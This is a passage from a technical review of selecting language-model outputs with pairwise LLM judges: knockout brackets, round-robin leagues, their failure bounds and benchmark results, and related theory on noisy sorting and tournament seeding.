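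The recursion also shows how success grows with N when K is fixed. While p_i is below one half, each round multiplies it by at least 1 + (q − 0.5). Once p_i passes one half, each round multiplies the failure rate by at most 1 − (q − 0.5), which is 0.8 for q = 0.7. Each extra round takes twice as many candidates, so the failure rate falls as a power of N, at least as fast as N^(−0.32) for q = 0.7. At that rate, halving the failure rate takes about 8.6 times as many candidates. This bound is cautious, because as the success rate nears 100%, the factor in the recursion approaches 0.6 per round, and halving the failure rate takes only about 2.6 times as many candidates. When N and K grow together, the first theorem gives a faster, exponential decline.

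An operator can also add rounds to a bracket later. Chen and colleagues suggest running a bracket of four and, if time remains, a second bracket with four new solutions. A match between the two winners then completes a bracket of eight, without wasting any earlier comparisons.

### Judges that prefer some wrong answers

The same recursion shows that a bracket does worse than a random pick when the judge is wrong more often than right. Suppose half the pool is correct, but the judge picks the correct output in only 40% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. The chance of a correct winner falls from 50% to 45%, 40%, 35% and 31% over four rounds. Repeating the calls makes the result worse. With a majority vote of five calls per match, the final success rate is 17%.

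The second assumption applies to every correct–incorrect pair, so a high average accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose 20% of the solutions are correct, 60% contain an obvious error and 20% contain a persuasive one. The judge prefers either a correct or a persuasive solution to an obviously wrong one 80% of the time, but it prefers a persuasive solution to a correct one 60% of the time. A correct solution then beats a random incorrect one 70% of the time, as in the worked example. Yet with one call per match, the bracket succeeds only 36% of the time with 16 candidates, compared with 53% in that example, and 31% of the time with 64.

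Accuracy rises and then falls here, as it can with majority voting. The early rounds remove the obvious errors. The later rounds mostly compare correct solutions with persuasive but incorrect ones, and the judge gets most of those comparisons wrong.

### Experiments on multiple-choice questions

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm mainly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on GPQA-diamond, a selected subset. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a mixture of the two, in which each model wrote half the solutions and made half the comparisons. They also ran smaller tests on GPQA-diamond with GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. These models date from mid-2024 to early 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date.

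The mixture's accuracy on GPQA rose from 45% with a single solution to 55% with a bracket of 64 and four calls per match. QwQ-32B's accuracy on GPQA-diamond rose from 60% to 72% with a bracket of 16 and two calls per match. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so this gain is about 24 questions.

For every model except Llama 3.1, the knockout consistently beat a majority vote over the same number of solutions. The knockout has the advantage of many extra calls in that comparison, but it also won with fewer calls than the vote. For the mixture, a knockout over eight solutions took 36 calls and was more accurate than a vote over 64. For QwQ-32B, a knockout over four solutions took 10 calls and beat a vote over 16. Judging a pair may take a different amount of compute from writing a solution, because the model reads two solutions and reasons about them. Still, the vote's accuracy had nearly levelled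 off, so extra samples were unlikely to close the gap.

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm only on tasks where voting is also possible. Besides GPQA, they used MMLU-Pro-S, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key. In principle, the algorithm works just as well on essays or research plans, but there the second assumption depends on whether a judge can recognise quality, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that it can.

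They also ran the knockout only once for each combination of model and dataset, because of the cost, and reported no error bars. The results for smaller pools are more stable because each plotted value is an average over all the brackets of that size, and a bracket of 64 contains two separate brackets of 32, four of 16 and so on. The value for N = 64 comes from only one bracket per question. The values for different pool sizes are not independent, because the smaller brackets are parts of the largest one.

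### Problems that satisfy the assumptions

The theorems, whose failure bounds go to zero, apply only to problems that satisfy both assumptions, so an accuracy of 55% doesn't contradict them. Over a whole benchmark, they guarantee that accuracy eventually reaches at least the share of problems that satisfy both assumptions.

Chen and colleagues tried to identify these problems from the results of the first run. They estimated p_gen as the share of the 64 solutions that were correct, and p_comp as the share of judge calls that were correct in matches between a correct and an incorrect solution, giving more weight to later rounds. Early rounds can make the judge look worse or better than it is because they include weak solutions, both correct and incorrect. A correct but poorly argued solution can lose to a better-written wrong one, and a strong solution can easily beat a hopeless one.

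They then kept the problems with an estimated p_comp above 0.5 and a pool containing both correct and incorrect solutions. They ran the knockout again on this subset with new solutions, because measuring accuracy on the run that selected the problems would have been circular. A correct solution that won the bracket in that run had necessarily won its late matches. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as N grew, more than twice the gain on the full benchmark. Raising the p_comp threshold to 0.6 or 0.7 brought accuracy closer to 100%.

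The result supports the theory's central claim that larger brackets help most where the judge is better than chance. But an operator can't use it to predict success on a new problem, because both estimates require the answer key. Accuracy also levelled off below 100%. Some problems probably passed the filter by luck, and a judge whose average is above 0.5 can still prefer particular wrong solutions.

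### More calls per match made little difference

The first theorem relies on a large K to make up for the judge's errors. In the experiments, raising K above two made little difference for Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 alone, and raising it above four made little difference for the mixture. Two calls are enough to show a model the solutions in both orders, and four are enough to do so with both models.

If errors had been independent, accuracy should have kept rising well beyond K = 4. At p_comp = 0.7, two calls per match would pick the right answer 70% of the time, four calls 78% and sixteen calls 95%. These figures assume that a coin toss settles a split vote. An even number of calls is then exactly as accurate as one call fewer, because the last call can only turn a one-vote lead into a tie or leave the leader ahead.

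Chen and colleagues attribute the flat result mainly to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They used 0.5 for writing solutions and only 0.1 for comparing them, so a judge given the same pair in the same order usually repeated its verdict, even when it was wrong.

A judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair is right with probability 1 on some pairs and 0 on others. The second assumption fails for every pair the judge gets wrong, so the first theorem no longer applies. The recursion can still hold if q is the share of correct–incorrect pairs the judge gets right. This would explain why accuracy rose with N but not with K, since new candidates create new pairs while more calls repeat old ones. However, q may fall in later rounds, because wrong solutions that get that far have already won several matches.

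Although repeating comparisons did not help, the knockout was more accurate when the judge reasoned step by step before giving a verdict than when it answered directly, especially with large pools. The recursion predicts a larger gain with larger pools because a small advantage in each match compounds over the rounds. With p_gen = 0.2, raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the success rate by three percentage points with two candidates and by 28 points with 64 candidates.

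### Engineering and philosophy questions

The benefit of a larger bracket also varied by subject. On the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro-S, accuracy rose well with N for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and the mixture. On the philosophy questions, it rose more for Llama 3.1 than for the other two.

Chen and colleagues suggest that it depends on what a side-by-side comparison can reveal. Two engineering solutions may differ at a particular step, and the judge can check that step even if it couldn't have solved the whole problem. A philosophy question may depend on what a particular author argued. If the model lacks that knowledge, comparing two answers gives it no new information, and p_comp may be close to or below 0.5. This is their intuition, which they didn't test separately, but it fits the difference between the models, whose knowledge may differ.

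Such differences are also the reason for mixing models. Chen and colleagues give an example with two problems and two models. The first model has p_gen = 0.2 and p_comp = 0.7 on the first problem. On the second problem, it never generates a correct solution and can only guess when comparing solutions. The second model has the same values with the problems swapped. Each model alone satisfies the assumptions on only one problem. An equal mixture has p_gen = 0.1 and p_comp = 0.6 on both, so a large enough knockout can solve both.

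With the mixture, keeping the failure rate below 0.1 takes 32 candidates and 231 calls per match by the first theorem, which raises the total from 841 to 7,193 calls per problem. A mixture can also fail on a problem that one of its models could solve alone. If one judge is right 70% of the time and the other only 20%, their average is 45%, so the bracket favours wrong solutions. On GPQA, the mixture helped overall, and more problems appeared to satisfy the assumptions with it than with either model alone.

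### Knockouts in later work

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used a bracket with a judge they had trained to tell expert answers from a model's own. On DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, a bracket of 16 answers raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 53.6% and of a 3-billion-parameter model from 49.1% to 57.9%. These models are small, but the gains are similar to those on GPQA.

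A judge's advantage over a vote also depends on the pool of candidates. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), returning a judge's top-ranked candidate beat majority voting by 4.3 to 10.6 percentage points on five benchmarks. In pools where correct candidates were present but outnumbered, the lead was 40.1 points with six candidates and 20.8 with sixteen. The judge added much less where voting already worked well.

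*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed independent test of a knockout, which served as a baseline for the paper's own method. The candidates were published solutions by many different models to problems from four 2025 mathematics competitions, and the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model. Each pool contained 10%, 20% or 50% of the available solutions. The knockout scored between 90.0% and 99.7%, and beat majority voting in eight of the twelve combinations of competition and pool size. Its four losses were on the two Harvard-MIT tournaments, with the 10% and 20% pools. On the February tournament, the knockout rose from 90.7% with a tenth of the solutions to 96.0% with half of them, while the vote rose from 92.7% to 94.0%. Each competition had only 30 problems, so these leads amount to less than one problem on average.

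The knockout did much worse when the pool came only from weak models. The next table gives Yao and colleagues' results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination for pools containing half of the solutions from the 3 to 30 lowest-ranked models. The last column gives the coverage of all those models' solutions, calculated from the number of problems that at least one of the models solved. Only half of the solutions entered the bracket, so this figure is an upper limit on their coverage.

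| Lowest-ranked models in the pool | Single solution | Majority vote | Knockout | Coverage of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2% | 19.6% | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 26.9% | 43.0% | 40.9% | 73.3% |
| 15 | 34.3% | 54.7% | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 40.9% | 71.5% | 69.4% | 93.3% |
| 30 | 52.1% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 96.7% |

With the three or five weakest models, the knockout scored slightly below a single random solution. The difference is less than one problem out of 30, so it may be noise, but the knockout did not improve accuracy, while voting nearly doubled it. With ten or more models, the knockout and the vote were within about three points of each other.

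The judge's preferences contained useful information, so the low scores can't be explained by a judge that was worse than chance. When Yao and colleagues compared every pair of answers and counted wins, the same judge reached 26.7% with the three weakest models and 34.3% with the five weakest. But the knockout did better on half of all the solutions to the same examination, scoring 96.0%, compared with 88.3% for counting wins among the four most common answers.

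On one problem from the November Harvard-MIT tournament, the bracket eliminated the correct answer. The pool held six solutions with five different answers, and only GPT-5-mini's answer, 254, was correct. It won in the first round and met the answer 128 in the second. The judge gave it a 0.4 probability of being the better solution, so it was eliminated. The answer 128 then lost the final to another wrong answer, 2. A majority vote would also have failed, because it would have chosen 128, the only answer that occurred twice.

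## Average win rate against a few opponents

The knockout's guarantee fails if the model can produce even one incorrect solution that the judge usually prefers to a correct one. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed a second algorithm, the league, which ranks candidates by their average result against several opponents. A correct solution can then lose to one rival and still come first.

### The league algorithm

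The model writes N solutions independently, as in the knockout. For each solution, the algorithm draws K opponents at random with replacement from the other N − 1 and asks the judge for one comparison per draw. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The algorithm returns the solution with the highest average score and breaks ties at random.

K is therefore the number of opponents each solution faces here, not the number of repeated calls on the same pair. The league takes N calls to write the solutions and N × K calls to compare them, and all the comparisons can run at once. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) uses the same idea for competitive programming, where the competitors are groups of programs that behave similarly.

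### The assumption and the bound

A solution's average win rate is its expected score against a random solution from the same model. Chen and colleagues assume that some correct solutions, which they call correct-and-strong, have a higher average win rate than every incorrect solution, by a margin of at least Δ. The model must write a correct-and-strong solution with a probability p_cs above zero. Other correct solutions can be weak, and the assumption puts no condition on them. The theorem is then

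P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_cs)^N + 2N × exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N × exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

Each term covers one way to fail:

- (1 − p_cs)^N is the chance that the pool contains no correct-and-strong solution.
- 2N × exp(−KΔ²/8) covers an unlucky choice of opponents or unlucky verdicts. It limits the chance that any candidate's measured average differs by Δ/4 or more from its true average against the rest of the pool.
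- 2N × exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8) covers an unrepresentative pool. It limits the chance that any candidate's true average against the pool differs by Δ/4 or more from its average against everything the model might write.

Both exponential terms come from Hoeffding's inequality, and the factor N comes from adding up the risk for all N candidates. If neither kind of error reaches Δ/4, every measured average is within Δ/2 of the true win rate. A correct-and-strong solution then has a higher measured average than every incorrect one, because its true win rate is higher by at least Δ.

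The bound is very loose. Suppose a problem has one correct and one incorrect answer, the model writes the correct one 20% of the time, and the judge picks it over the incorrect one 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that the margin Δ is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, however common the correct answer is. Their formula requires 2,375 candidates with 2,374 opponents each, or about 5.6 million calls, for a failure rate below 0.1. The knockout's first theorem requires 841 calls for the same problem.

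Most of that excess comes from the term for an unrepresentative pool. With only two answers, the correct one has the higher average in any pool that contains both, so this term is unnecessary. Without it, Hoeffding's inequality gives 16 candidates with 324 opponents each, or about 5,200 calls. That is still six times the knockout's figure, because the league's bound must cover the measured averages of all 16 candidates, while the knockout's must cover only the four matches on one path.

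The margin can also be much smaller than one would expect from the judge's accuracy. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the correct answer A and a wrong answer B each make up a share α of the outputs, and both beat a third answer, C, 90% of the time. A and B differ in average win rate only because of their matches against each other, so the margin is 2α × (p − 0.5), where p is the chance that A beats B. At α = 0.1 and p = 0.7, the margin is 0.04 instead of 0.2, and the number of opponents in the bound rises at least 25-fold.

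### Two examples with three answers

The league can work with a judge that gets some pairs wrong, but its assumption isn't strictly weaker than the knockout's. Chen and colleagues prove this with two small examples, C.3 and C.4 in their paper. In both, the model writes the correct answer A 20% of the time and the wrong answers B and C 20% and 60% of the time. When two identical answers are compared, each is equally likely to win.

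The table shows the judge's preferences and the average win rates. The last three rows show the results of the knockout's round-by-round calculation on the same numbers, with one judge call per match.

| | Example C.3 | Example C.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) beats B | 60% | 40% |
| A (correct) beats C | 60% | 90% |
| B beats C | 90% | 50% |
| Average win rate of A | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Average win rate of B | 0.72 | 0.52 |
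| Average win rate of C | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Knockout returns A, N = 16 | 35% | 58% |
| Knockout returns A, N = 64 | 44% | 63% |
| Knockout returns A, N = 1,024 | 64% | 49% |

In C.3, the correct answer beats each rival 60% of the time, so the knockout's assumption holds. But B beats C 90% of the time, and C is the most common opponent, so B has the highest average win rate. A large league will almost always return B. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, note that results against poor performers can by themselves decide which option has the best average.

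In C.4, the correct answer, A, loses to B 60% of the time, so the knockout's assumption fails. A still has the best average win rate, because it beats the common answer C far more often than B does, so a large league will return A. The knockout's success rate peaks at about 63% and then declines as rounds are added, because the later rounds eliminate C and leave A to face B.

The assumptions determine the results with unlimited computation, but results in a small pool can differ. With 16 candidates and one call per match, the knockout does better in C.4, where its assumption fails, than in C.3, where that assumption holds.

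A league's result depends on which other candidates are in the pool, even if the judge's preference within every pair stays the same. In C.3, the correct answer has the best average whenever C makes up less than a quarter of the outputs, so filtering out obviously bad candidates before the league would help. In C.4, the correct answer leads only if C makes up more than a fifth, so the same filter would make the league choose B. In a knockout, a candidate has to win every match on its path. Wins over weak opponents can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one that it has to meet and usually loses to, but a single loss eliminates the correct answer.

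Repeating the judge calls would also correct the result of the league in C.3 if the judge's errors were independent. If a majority of 25 calls decided each match, A would beat either rival about 85% of the time, and its average win rate would rise to 0.78. B already wins nearly all its matches with C, so its average would rise only to 0.73.

### The Borda score

Researchers who study how to find the best option from noisy comparisons call the average win rate the Borda score. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) argue that it is often a better criterion than beating every rival. Some option always has the highest Borda score, but there may be no option that beats all the others.

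Jamieson and colleagues give the example of people choosing between T-shirt designs. One design beats each of the others 51% of the time. A second design loses narrowly to the first but beats all the rest every time. They say the second should win, which is sensible when the aim is to please as many people as possible. Example C.3 has the same structure, but the narrow, consistent winner is the correct answer. When a task has a right answer, beating bad candidates by a wide margin is only indirect evidence of being right.

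Jamieson and colleagues also prove that if all win chances lie between 3/8 and 5/8, any method that reliably finds the option with the best Borda score needs a number of comparisons proportional to the sum of 1/(gap)² over the other options, where each gap is the distance from the best score. Choosing opponents more cleverly can't remove this dependence unless the preferences have structure to exploit. In two web-search datasets, they found that comparisons with a small, well-chosen set of opponents were enough to show which of two options had the better score. Adaptive schedules for choosing programs also direct comparisons to where they are most informative, whereas the league draws opponents at random.

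### Four or five opponents

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues ran the league as a full round robin with four judge calls per pair. On GPQA, the accuracy of the mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 rose from 45% with a single solution to 53% with 16 candidates. Given the same candidates, the league was sometimes more accurate than the knockout and sometimes less, and the differences were generally small. As with the knockout, they ran each test only once.

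The league and the knockout can solve different problems even when their totals are similar. In one combination of model and dataset, out of more than 1,000 problems, the league solved 66 that the knockout missed. The knockout presumably solved a similar number that the league missed. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the knockout's result depends on how the bracket is drawn.

Chen and colleagues estimated each problem's margin as the win rate of the best correct candidate minus that of the best incorrect one. If a pool contains both correct and incorrect candidates, the league succeeds exactly when this estimate is positive. As in the similar test of the knockout, they used the answer key to select problems that approximately met the assumption, then ran new trials on them. They reported a 25% increase in accuracy for the mixture.

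They also varied the number of opponents for each of the 16 candidates. Accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about four or five opponents, close to the accuracy of the full round robin. A single opponent can distort a ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which ranks models by their win rates, found that the ranking was very sensitive to which model was used as the single baseline opponent.

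The theorem doesn't explain why so few opponents were enough, since its bound requires thousands at a margin of 0.2. Part of the reason is that each match used four calls, so five opponents meant 20 calls per candidate. The mix of problems probably matters too. A few opponents are enough when the margin is wide, and adding more doesn't help when an incorrect solution has the best average. More opponents help only when a correct solution leads by a narrow margin, and GPQA may contain few such problems.

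The next table gives the cost for 16 candidates with four judge calls per match, leaving out the 16 calls that write the solutions.

| Schedule | Matches | Judge calls | Saving against a full round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 120 | 480 | – |
| League, five opponents each | 80 | 320 | 33% |
| League, four opponents each | 64 | 256 | 47% |
| Four opponents each, every result counted for both candidates | 32 | 128 | 73% |
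| Knockout | 15 | 60 | 88% |

The published league draws opponents for each candidate and counts each result only for that candidate. Counting it for both candidates would halve the number of matches, but their averages would no longer be independent. The saving over comparing every pair also grows with the pool. At N = 64, four opponents each would take 256 matches instead of 2,016, but Chen and colleagues tested different numbers of opponents only at N = 16.

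The knockout was about as accurate as a four-opponent league and used less than a quarter as many judge calls. The league's practical advantage is that it finishes sooner. An operator might also choose it for tasks where the judge is known to get certain pairs wrong.

### One persuasive wrong answer

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect solution with an unusually high average win rate breaks the league's assumption. Suppose 31 of 32 candidates are correct, and the judge prefers the incorrect one to any of them 60% of the time. Its average win rate is 0.60, while each correct candidate averages just under 0.50 because it mostly meets other correct candidates. With enough comparisons, the league returns the incorrect one. In a knockout with one call per match, the incorrect candidate would have to win five matches in a row, which happens about 8% of the time.

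This may explain some of the results of Yao and colleagues, who also tested methods that compare the different answers in a pool and rank them by their overall record. On the November Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, counting wins fell from 84.1% accuracy with a tenth of the available solutions to 68.3% with half of them, while the knockout rose from 90.0% to 94.0%. A single random solution was right 87.7% of the time.

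Their tests with weak models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination include a closer equivalent of the league. They fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to comparisons between every pair of answers. When every pair is compared, these ratings rank answers in the same order as average win rates. With answers from the 15 lowest-ranked models, the ratings scored 76.3% and the knockout scored 57.9%. With the 30 lowest-ranked models, the ratings fell to 60.7% and the knockout rose to 83.6%.

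These methods count each distinct answer once, however many solutions support it. Adding stronger models therefore produces more copies of the correct answer without improving its record, while new wrong answers can still enter the ranking. In the knockout, by contrast, every copy of the correct answer competes separately. One variant of Yao and colleagues' own method takes the number of copies into account by combining average win rates with a vote weighted by the judge's separate rating of each solution. With the 30 lowest-ranked models, it scored 91.7%, compared with 88.2% for the weighted vote alone.

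## When the judge repeats its mistakes

The guarantees for the knockout and the league assume that judge calls are independent, so enough calls will show which candidate the judge usually picks. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, using more than two or four calls per match made little difference. Theorists of sorting and of sports tournaments have worked out what a procedure can still guarantee when errors don't average out.

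### Fresh noise and persistent errors

One line of research, which goes back to Feige and colleagues in 1994, assumes that every comparison has some chance of being wrong and that repeating it gives a new, independent answer. Under this assumption, an ordinary sorting algorithm can sort n items reliably if it repeats each comparison a number of times proportional to log n and takes the majority answer. This can reduce the chance of a wrong majority to about 1/n² per comparison, which is low enough for the whole order to be correct with high probability.

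Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, studied persistent errors instead. Each pair has a single answer, which never changes and is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ for some fixed γ > 0. Errors on different pairs are independent. Perfect sorting is impossible because only one noisy answer bears on the order of two items that are neighbours in the true ranking. Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers puts every item within O(log n) places of its true position, where n is the number of items. According to *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018), no algorithm can improve on that rate.

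The limit applies to choosing a single candidate too. Suppose the judge is right on 70% of pairs, whichever candidates it compares. The best and second-best candidates are each 70% likely to beat any third candidate, so their results against the rest of the pool don't show which of them is better. The only evidence is the judge's one answer on that pair, so no schedule can pick the best candidate more than 70% of the time. This matters mainly when only one of the two is correct.

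Persistent errors can still average out over different opponents. Suppose only one of 256 candidates is correct, it beats each wrong candidate with probability 0.7, and matches between wrong candidates are coin tosses. In a knockout, the correct candidate must win eight matches in a row. The chance of that is 6%, and repeating each comparison doesn't raise it. In a full round robin, the correct candidate wins about 179 of its 255 matches, while a typical wrong candidate wins about 127, give or take eight. The correct candidate comes first more than 99.9% of the time, but the round robin takes 32,640 comparisons.

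That calculation relies on errors being independent between pairs, which is optimistic for a language model. A fluent but mistaken proof that misleads the judge once will probably do so against other opponents.

Real judges usually make errors that are partly random from call to call and partly persistent. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 25% of the time on the rest. A single call is then right 70% of the time. A majority of five calls raises this to 76%, but with very many calls it settles at 75%, the share of pairs that the judge usually gets right. On the other quarter, a majority of five calls lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 25% to 10%.

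### A judge that can't see small differences

*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (2015), by Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, models the judge's errors without assuming they are random. Each candidate has a hidden quality value. If two values differ by more than a threshold δ, the judge picks the better candidate. Otherwise, it may give either answer, even the one that most harms the procedure. The idea comes from the just noticeable difference in psychology, which is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect.

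The path from the best candidate's starting place in the bracket to the final has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches. Under this model, the judge can pick the worse candidate in a match only if the two differ in quality by at most δ, so each match on the path loses at most δ. The winner is therefore at most δ × ⌈log₂ N⌉ below the best candidate.

A bracket of eight can lose that much. Suppose the candidates have qualities 3δ, 2δ, δ and five zeros. The first half of the bracket pairs 3δ with 2δ and δ with 0, and the second half contains only zeros. In the first round, the judge wrongly prefers 2δ to 3δ and correctly prefers δ to 0. It then wrongly prefers δ to 2δ in the second round and 0 to δ in the final. Each mistake is between candidates only δ apart, but the winner is 3δ worse than the best candidate.

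A full round robin limits the loss to 2δ, whatever the size of the pool. Let W be the candidate with the most wins and B any candidate that beat it. W must have beaten some candidate that beat B. Otherwise, B would have beaten W and everyone W beat, which would give B more wins than W. So W either beat each other candidate or beat someone that did. The loser of a match is at most δ better than the winner, so no candidate is more than 2δ better than W.

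In the pool of eight, the worst case for a round robin is a three-way tie. The judge wrongly prefers 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, but correctly prefers 3 to 1. If all three beat every zero, each has six wins, and the tie-break may choose the candidate with value 1, which is 2δ below the best.

No deterministic procedure can guarantee a candidate less than 2δ below the best. Ajtai and colleagues prove this with three candidates, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the procedure returns A, the values could be 0 for A, δ for B and 2δ for C, in which case only the judge's preference for C over A is correct. The preferences are symmetric, so the same argument applies if the procedure returns B or C.

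This matters more in larger pools. Suppose a judge can't reliably separate essays whose marks differ by five points or less out of 100. The winner of a round robin will be at most ten points below the best essay, whatever the pool size. A knockout has the same limit with four essays, but its winner can be 20 points below the best with 16 essays and 40 points below with 256.

Ajtai and colleagues also give a cheaper method with the same 2δ guarantee:

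1. Choose about √N of the remaining candidates and run a round robin among them.
2. Compare the winner with every remaining candidate, and remove all those that lose to it.
3. Repeat until about √N candidates are left, then run a final round robin and return its winner.

If the best candidate survives to the final round robin, the earlier proof applies. If some winner removes it on the way, that winner is at most δ below the best, so it also beats and removes everything more than 2δ below the best. The method takes at most 2N^(3/2) comparisons. For 256 candidates, that is 8,192, compared with 32,640 for a full round robin. For 16 candidates, the limit is 128, slightly more than the 120 comparisons of a full round robin, so there is no reason to use it on a pool that small.

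The model suits graded quality better than right-or-wrong answers. If correct answers have value 1 and incorrect ones 0, δ must be at least 1 as soon as the judge prefers one incorrect answer to a correct one. The round robin's guarantee of 2δ then spans the whole scale, so even an incorrect pick satisfies it. The guarantee is useful only where the judge's mistakes are confined to candidates of nearly equal quality.

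### Cycles and the draw

In a cycle, the seeding, which is the placing of candidates in the bracket, can decide the result by itself. Suppose the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a fourth candidate, D, loses to everyone. Four candidates can form only three different brackets:

| First round | First-round winners | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A wins |
| B–D and A–C | B and C | B wins |
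| C–D and A–B | C and A | C wins |

The candidate drawn against D in the first round wins the bracket. If only A is correct, a random draw selects A one time in three, and extra judge calls don't improve those odds. A round robin ends in a tie, since A, B and C have two wins each.

Computer scientists have studied how far an organiser who knows the result of every possible match in advance could exploit this. The tournament fixing problem is to determine whether there is a seeding with which the organiser's favourite candidate wins.

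Vu, Altman and Shoham (2009) showed that finding such a seeding is NP-hard when each match is either certain or a coin toss, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Gaspers, Mackenzie and colleagues, in *Fixing a Balanced Knockout Tournament*, later proved the same for brackets in which every result is certain. But these results concern the worst cases, and many candidates have winning seedings that are easy to find.

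Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, proved that the candidate with the most wins in a round robin can always win some bracket with the same match results. Her results are for pools whose size is a power of two. She also studied kings, which are candidates that beat every other candidate either directly or by beating someone who does. In Ajtai and colleagues' model, every king is within 2δ of the best. A king that beats at least half the field can always win some bracket, but one that beats slightly fewer may be unable to win any.

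A pool of eight shows why. Suppose X beats three candidates and loses to the other four. One of the three, Y, beats all four of the candidates that beat X, and the other two beat none of them. For X to win, the four must be eliminated by Y or by each other, so Y and the four would all have to be in a part of the bracket that Y wins. But Y has to lose by the final, so that part can hold at most four candidates. X therefore can't win under any seeding, even though it is within 2δ of the best.

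A much weaker candidate can sometimes win a bracket of 16, because it has to beat only four others. Suppose Z beats only four candidates, and each of those four beats the other 11. The bracket can be seeded so that Z meets one of the four in each round, after that candidate has eliminated everyone else in its part of the bracket. Z then wins, although it would lose 11 of its 15 matches in a round robin.

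Even a fairly accurate judge can let a weak candidate win. In *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) assumed that the candidates have a true order and that the judge's errors are persistent and independent between pairs. They proved that once the error rate is on the order of (ln n)/n for n candidates, almost certainly every candidate, including the worst, wins under some seeding. For 256 candidates, (ln n)/n is about 2%, though the required error rate may differ from this by a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

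### What random seeding changes

These theorems are about whether a favourable bracket exists, and *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) points out that they assume an organiser who may choose any bracket. An operator choosing among model outputs has no favourite and doesn't know the results in advance. The operator risks an unlucky draw, or an order of candidates that happens to favour a wrong output, for example because outputs from the same prompt sit next to each other.

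Random seeding removes any systematic effect of the original order and makes the worst draws rare. Z wins only if the four candidates it beats fall into four different parts of the bracket, which happens in about one draw in 21. The 3δ loss in the eight-candidate bracket requires the candidate with value 3 to meet 2 in the first round, with 1 in the neighbouring match, which also happens in one draw in 21.

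Running several random brackets can reduce the remaining luck of the draw. Suppose the strongest of 16 candidates beats 14 others and loses only to a candidate that all the others beat. The two can meet only in the first round, so the strongest candidate wins in 14 of 15 random draws, or 93%. Taking the majority winner of three random brackets raises this to almost 99% and requires at most 45 matches. Vassilevska Williams cites a related result by Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky, who found that randomising over brackets, including unbalanced ones, comes much closer to the round-robin winner than any known fixed bracket.

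Averaging over brackets can't settle a true cycle. In the four-candidate example, A, B and C each win a third of all draws, so the most frequent winner over many brackets depends on chance. Random seeding also doesn't protect against a wrong candidate that the judge prefers to nearly everything, because that candidate can win from any position. Guan and Du report that early elimination through a hard draw is rarely a concern in practice.

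### A rare but persuasive wrong answer

A large bracket can fail even if such a candidate is very rare. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are correct, 69% are wrong in an ordinary way, and 1% are wrong but persuasive. The judge prefers persuasive answers to either of the other kinds 80% of the time, and correct answers to ordinary wrong ones 80% of the time.

Let c, o and w be the shares of correct, ordinary wrong and persuasive wrong candidates in one round. The shares in the next round are

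c′ = c² + 2 × 0.8 × c × o + 2 × 0.2 × c × w,

w′ = w² + 2 × 0.8 × w × (1 − w),

o′ = 1 − c′ − w′.

In the first round, c rises to 0.09 + 0.3312 + 0.0012 = 0.42, and w rises from 0.01 to 0.016. The table continues the recursion for later rounds. The fifth column shows the success rate if all the wrong answers were ordinary. One judge call decides each match, except in the last column, which shows the results for the original pool if a majority of five independent calls decides each match.

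| Candidates N | Correct winner | Ordinary wrong winner | Persuasive wrong winner | Correct, no persuasive answers | Correct, five calls per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 56% | 41% | 3% | 57% | 69% |
| 16 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 84% | 86% |
| 32 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 92% | 79% |
| 64 | 81% | 3% | 15% | 96% | 64% |
| 128 | 76% | 1% | 23% | 99% | 44% |
| 256 | 66% | 1% | 34% | 99% | 22% |

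Success peaks at 83% with 32 candidates and falls to 38% with 1,024. The cause is the same as in the earlier knockout example with obvious and persuasive errors, but here the persuasive answers start at 1% of the pool instead of 20%. A persuasive answer survives a round 80% of the time, while only half of all candidates do, so the persuasive share grows about 1.6-fold per round.

Five independent judge calls per match help in small brackets but hurt in large ones. They raise the chance that a persuasive wrong answer beats a correct one from 80% to 94%, so the share of persuasive wrong answers among the remaining candidates nearly doubles each round. The best bracket size falls from 32 candidates to 16.

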